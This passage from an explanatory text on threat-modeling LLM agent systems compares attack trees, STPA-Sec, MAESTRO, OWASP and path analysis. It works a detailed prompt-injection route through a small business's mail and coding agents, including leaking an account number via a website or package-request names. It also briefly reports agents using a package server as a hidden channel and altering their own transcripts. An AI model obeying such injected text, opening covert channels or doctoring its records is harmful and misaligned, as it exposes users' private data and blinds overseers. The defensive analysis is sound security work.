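Where boundaries are drawn also matters. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones and assumes that data flows within a zone are secure because its parts trust one another. If OpenAI had drawn a single zone around its research environment, the same assumption would have excluded the message board from the analysis.

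### Attack trees

Schneier popularised attack trees in a 1999 article. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the analyst repeatedly breaks it down into steps. Some steps are alternatives, while others are all necessary. This small tree uses made-up costs:

```
Learn Alice's account number (A or B)
  A. Steal it from her mail provider (both steps)
       copy the disk                     $20,000
       obtain the encryption key         $50,000
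  B. Make her assistant send it (both steps)
       get an email into her inbox            $1
       write text that the model obeys      $100
```

The analyst adds the costs of necessary steps and takes the cheapest of the alternatives:

cost of the goal = min(20,000 + 50,000, 1 + 100) = $101

Stronger encryption would make A more expensive, but the attacker would still pay $101. Attack trees are useful for finding this kind of wasted effort.

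The last line of the tree is the weak point, because nobody can give a stable estimate of what it costs an attacker to produce text that a model will obey. An injection that fails once may work on the hundredth attempt, or against the next version of the model. A tree also leaves out any branch the analyst did not think of. Because it starts from an attacker's goal, it omits accidents, such as the reply that gave Marco the sales figures.

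### STPA-Sec

William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT introduced STPA-Sec in 2013. They adapted it from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for preventing accidents in systems such as aircraft. It starts from the losses the owner cannot accept:

1. The analysts list those losses, such as a stranger learning Alice's account number, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. They draw who controls what. Alice instructs the assistant, the assistant calls its tools, and the results return as feedback.
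3. For each control action, they work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for ways each unsafe action could happen, including through an attacker, and write constraints to prevent it.

An action can be unsafe in four ways. For sending a message, these might be:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The assistant never answers the bank's warning about a suspicious payment |
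| It happens when it should not | The assistant sends the account number to a stranger |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant sends the number before Alice has checked the address |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps answering an automatic reply |

This approach suits a component whose behaviour depends on the text it reads. The analysts can require that the number go only to Alice's bank without predicting whether an injection, a model error or an ordinary bug would send it elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking, even though no attacker was involved.

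It is less suited to leaks that build up over several individually harmless actions, like the separate answers that together revealed John's health worries. It also depends on what engineers include in the control diagram. Engineers who thought of OpenAI's package server only as a source of software would not have drawn it as a way for agents to influence one another.

### Layers and lists for agents

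*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposed MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. An analyst assigns each part of the system to a layer, checks a list of threats for that layer, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The remaining steps are to rank the risks, then plan, implement and monitor defences.

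In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an attacker exploits a flaw in a container to put false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. Checking each layer separately would not reveal the full consequence. But MAESTRO provides much more guidance on individual layers than on their interactions. For interactions, it provides five broad categories, such as lateral movement and data leakage, and a general instruction to consider how a weakness in one layer could affect others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the framework to ten layers in three domains.

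OWASP instead lists 17 threats to agents, numbered T1 to T17. Six questions lead the analyst to the relevant ones:

- Does the agent decide its own steps?
- Does it rely on stored memory?
- Does it use tools?
- Does it depend on authentication?
- Does it need people to take part?
- Does it work with other agents?

OWASP recommends that teams choose a method that suits them, and deliberately does not prescribe a full one. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the list to groups of agents.

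One of OWASP's sample threat models covers an office assistant with access to email, files and a calendar. In it, a hidden instruction makes the assistant search for sensitive data and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. A team that had considered only outgoing email could miss that route. However, eight of the model's eleven threats begin with an indirect prompt injection. They have different names, including tool misuse, goal manipulation and identity spoofing, but much of the attack is the same. A long list of threats can therefore make a system seem to have many separate weaknesses when one change would deal with most of them.

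### Following an attack from start to finish

Yang and colleagues organise a threat model around the route an attack takes. They describe each route in three parts:

attacker's position → interfaces crossed → resulting harm

The attacker can control content outside the system, act as an ordinary user, control one of the agents, or control shared infrastructure such as a router or memory store. The analyst also has to state what the attacker can change from that position and for how long. From there, the attack crosses one or more of six interfaces:

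| Interface | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Admission | Outside text, data or agents enter the system |
| Message transfer | One agent sends something to another |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates a task or uses a tool |
| Collective commitment | Several agents' outputs become one decision |
| Detection and intervention | A monitor observes or stops something |

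The route ends in one of seven kinds of harm. Two matter most for Alice. Private information can reach someone who should not have it, or an agent can use its authority for a purpose nobody approved. The others are the spread of an attack beyond the agent it entered through, hidden dependence between supposedly independent agents, corrupted group decisions, changed goals and loss of service.

Yang and colleagues' main example is the familiar attack in which honest agents pass a stranger's text to an agent with powerful tools. Each step can look legitimate to the agent that performs it. The analyst can see the violation only by following both the content and the authority from start to finish.

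### A threat model for Alice's two agents

Suppose Alice now runs a small business with two agents. Her mail agent reads email, writes tasks in a shared document store and can message approved contacts. Her coding agent maintains her website and a bookkeeping script. Both agents share an error log and a package cache, which is a server that keeps copies of software.

Alice wants to prevent two losses. A stranger could learn her account number, which would be a loss of confidentiality, or choose the payment details on her website, which would be a loss of integrity.

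| Principal | Authority |
|---|---|
| Alice | Controls both agents and all her files |
| Mail agent | Reads email, writes tasks, messages approved contacts |
| Coding agent | Reads tasks and accounts, runs commands in a sandbox, publishes pages |
| Stranger | Sends email, reads the website |
| Package publishers | Supply software and its documentation |

Data crosses trust boundaries at the inbox, the website and the cache's connection to publishers. The notes folder, where the mail agent leaves tasks, is another boundary because the two agents have different authority. The log and the cache are also boundaries, although a designer might not think of them as places where agents communicate.

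The account number has the label (Alice, bank; trusted), and a stranger's email has the label (Alice, stranger; untrusted). Anyone can read the website, so only public data may go there. Payment details must also be labelled trusted.

The next step is to list every connection and whatever check already guards it. Each row is an edge in the model:

| Edge | From → to | Expected content | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
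| 1 | Stranger → mail agent | Email | Sender's address is genuine |
| 2 | Mail agent → notes folder | Tasks | Agent may write there |
| 3 | Notes folder → coding agent | Tasks | Agent may read there |
| 4 | Accounts folder → coding agent | Bookkeeping data | Agent may read there |
| 5 | Coding agent → website | Pages | Destination is Alice's website |
| 6 | Mail agent → contacts | Messages | Recipient is on the approved list |
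| 7 | Both agents → error log | Fault reports | None |
| 8 | Error log → coding agent | Fault reports | Agent may read there |
| 9 | Publishers → package cache | Software | Signature is valid |
| 10 | Package cache → both agents | Software | Agent may read there |
| 11 | Both agents → package cache | Software they have built | Agent may write there |

An edge can carry more than its expected content. A fault report might quote the subject line of an email, and a software package can contain any file. Edges 7, 8, 10 and 11 therefore give the agents unplanned channels.

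To find out what the stranger can influence, the analyst marks the stranger, then marks everything that receives data from a marked part, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. The first round marks the mail agent. The second adds the notes folder, the contacts, the log and the cache, the third adds the coding agent, and the fourth adds the website. Starting from other sources in the same way gives this table, which shows one short route to each action:

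| Source | Message to a contact | Command in the sandbox | Page on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | 1, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Publisher's documentation | 9, 10, 6 | 9, 10 | 9, 10, 5 |
| Account number | 4, 11, 10, 6 | 4 | 4, 5 |

This is a worst case. It assumes that an agent may pass on anything it reads, so a route in the table is possible but not necessarily likely.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, single out systems that combine untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. Someone who inspected Alice's agents separately might conclude that neither has all three, because the mail agent cannot read her accounts and the coding agent cannot open her mail. In the trace, however, the stranger's text can still reach the coding agent.

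### A path on which every check passes

The stranger could use the shortest route to the website like this:

1. The stranger emails Alice to report that her contact page lacks payment details, and suggests copying them from her accounts. The sender's address is genuine.
2. The mail agent writes this down as a website task. It has permission to write in the notes folder.
3. Alice asks the coding agent to finish the open website tasks. It has permission to read them.
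4. The coding agent opens the accounts folder, which it may do because it maintains the bookkeeping script.
5. It publishes a page with the account number. The proxy confirms that the destination is Alice's own website and lets the page through.
6. The stranger visits the website and reads the number.

In Yang and colleagues' terms, an outside attacker's text passes through admission, state propagation and an authorised action, resulting in a confidentiality breach. The coding agent also used its access to the accounts for a purpose Alice never approved.

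Taking tools away from the mail agent when it opens a stranger's email, as in Dongol's fence theorem, would not prevent this, because the coding agent's tools do the damage.

### Closing the path with labels

One solution is to keep the email's label on the task and have a monitor outside the model check that label before the coding agent publishes anything. Once the agent has read both the task and the account number, the join of their labels is (Alice; untrusted), so the monitor blocks the agent from publishing the result on a public website. It would also prevent the untrusted task from determining the payment details.

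The analyst must now repeat the trace, looking for where data loses its label. The error log is one such place, because it stores plain text. If the mail agent fails to process an email and quotes the subject line in the log, the coding agent may later read that line as trusted. The stranger could then change the payment details through edges 1, 7, 8 and 5. A fault report from the bookkeeping script could also quote the account number, which a later session might publish. The cache creates both problems too.

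To close these routes, the system must preserve labels in the log and the cache, or treat everything from them as both private and untrusted. Bhattarai and Vu similarly limit their own design's guarantee to tools that go through the monitor and to channels that have labels.

Labels also have a drawback here. Software documentation comes from strangers, so a coding agent that reads it may need Alice's approval before it can change the payment details.

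### Closing the path by dividing authority

Alice could instead replace the coding agent with a bookkeeping agent that can read her accounts but not publish, and a website agent that can publish but not read her accounts. Edges 4 and 5 would then belong to different agents.

The shared log and cache would still connect the agents. The bookkeeping agent could write the account number in a fault report, and the website agent could read it there. Separate logs and a read-only cache would remove those connections. The table would then show the account number reaching only the bookkeeping agent and its own log.

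But the table is missing a twelfth edge, from the cache to the publishers. When the cache does not have a package, it sends a publisher a request containing the package's name. The bookkeeping agent could leak the account number by requesting a package with the number in its name, much as Alice's original assistant put the number in a web address. Stocking the cache in advance and disconnecting it from the internet would close that route. In the version with labels, the monitor would have to check package requests as carefully as web pages.

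Dividing authority does nothing for Alice's second concern, because the stranger's task still reaches the website agent.

| Design | Can a stranger learn the number? | Can a stranger change the payment details? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
| Labels on tasks only | Yes, through the log or cache | Yes, through the log or cache |
| Labels on every channel, with checks on package requests | No known route | No known route |
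| Divided authority, shared log and cache | Yes | Yes |
| Divided authority, separate logs, disconnected cache | No known route | Yes, through the tasks |

The third row depends on correct labels and a working monitor. If labels were combined with divided authority, a labelling mistake alone could not expose the number, and Alice could approve every change to the payment details herself.

### Five questions about a defence

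Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking which path each one targets, what it can observe, where it intervenes, what it has to trust, and how the system recovers. For Alice's two options, the answers are:

| Question | Labels on every channel | Divided authority |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Private data going out, and untrusted text controlling payment details | Private data going out |
| Observation | Labels on all files, messages and tool calls | None needed during a run |
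| Intervention | Just before data leaves or a page changes | Before the agents start |
| Trust | Labels, monitor, and every store that keeps labels | Permissions, sandboxes, and the separation of logs and caches |
| Recovery | Labels help find copies | The website agent can be shut down without stopping the bookkeeping |

Neither option undoes a leak. If the number has appeared on the website, Alice can take the page down, but a visitor may have copied it, so she may need a new account number. She also has to delete the stranger's task and find everything the agents derived from it, including log entries and cached files. Otherwise, an agent could read the same text later and repeat the mistake. Yang and colleagues add that someone should then verify the system is secure again.

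This work requires a record of how each file and action came about. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on such records and proposes a graph that distinguishes evidence supporting a decision from information that merely influenced it. For example, the stranger's email influenced the decision to publish but did not justify it. The review also found that few works report protecting their records against tampering. OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts, so a graph built from unprotected records could lead Alice to the wrong source.

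### Do these methods find real flaws?

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues tested three threat-modeling methods on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. The system had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. They chose the methods through a literature search and compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications, which is separate from its list for agents.

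Nine of the ten categories applied to this system. These are the ones each method covered:

| Category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | yes | yes | yes |
| Poisoned data or models | yes | yes | yes |
| Excessive use of resources | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain | no | no | no |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | no | no | no |
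| Excessive agency | no | no | no |
| Leak of the system prompt | no | no | no |
| Misinformation | no | no | no |

All three methods missed more than half of the categories. The gaps that matter for Alice include excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or more tools than it should have, and unsafe handling of output, which includes carrying out whatever the model writes. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI did identify prompt injection, but they flagged all four of the processes under study, so the developers learn that injections are a concern but not which one could do serious damage.

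Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods, though they had only read a report on the results and had not used the methods themselves. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software tool. One developer said that without help, the team would not have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services.

The study shows gaps in the methods' coverage, but not how many real flaws they find. The researchers did not attack the system to check the threats, and matching each method's findings to OWASP's categories took judgement. The study also covered only one system and did not include MAESTRO, the path method or OWASP's guidance for agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to a prototype that monitors networks, but a demonstration like this cannot show that another method would have done worse.

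Evidence about the older methods is not very reassuring either. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, Scandariato and colleagues found that STRIDE was time-consuming and that analysts using it still missed threats. Mbaka and colleagues found that written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than data-flow diagrams for checking whether an analysis was complete.

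A more demanding test would give analysts the design of a system that later failed, without telling them what happened. OpenAI's package server would be a good case. Researchers could count how many teams found the message channel, and record how many false alarms each team raised and how long it took.

### Too many parts, hidden channels and changing systems

A common objection is that a model of the whole system has no natural limit. Alice's agents depend on her mail provider, which depends on other companies, and so on. The number of possible one-way connections also grows quickly:

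connections among n parts ≤ n × (n − 1)

Ten parts can have up to 90 connections, and a hundred can have up to 9,900. The number of routes through them grows much faster. But the marking procedure does not need to list every route, because it marks each part only once. Analysts can also start from a few unacceptable losses, as in STPA-Sec, and leave out parts that cannot contribute to them. Where they stop the analysis, they should write down their assumptions, for example that Alice's bank keeps her account number secret.

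Channels missing from the threat model are harder to deal with. Listing every place where one part can write and another can read would have revealed OpenAI's package server and Alice's error log. Engineers can also put a harmless marker in an email and search for it in every log, file and outgoing message. This finds only the channels used during the test, so the sandbox should block any connection missing from the table. A connection omitted by mistake is then more likely to break something visibly than to leak data unnoticed. Blocking unlisted connections does not stop signals sent through permitted ones, such as the timing of requests.

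Agents can also change the system while it is running, by adding tools, saving memories or starting other agents. *Securing Agentic AI* criticises STRIDE for treating a system's boundaries as relatively fixed. It also criticises PASTA, a seven-stage method built around simulated attacks, for assuming fixed data flows. Alice's table has the same problem if nobody updates it. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking changes in the system's members, their connections, where stored information came from and the authority each agent can reach. A monitor could block a new tool until someone has added its edges and repeated the trace.

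Some guarantees can fail when an agent creates another agent, even if no new tool is added. Certain voting systems reach a correct decision as long as fewer than a third of the members are malicious, so a group of seven agents can tolerate two malicious ones. If one of those two creates another malicious agent that can vote, three of the eight members are malicious and the guarantee no longer holds. The threat model for such a group has to specify who can create agents and whether the new agents can vote.
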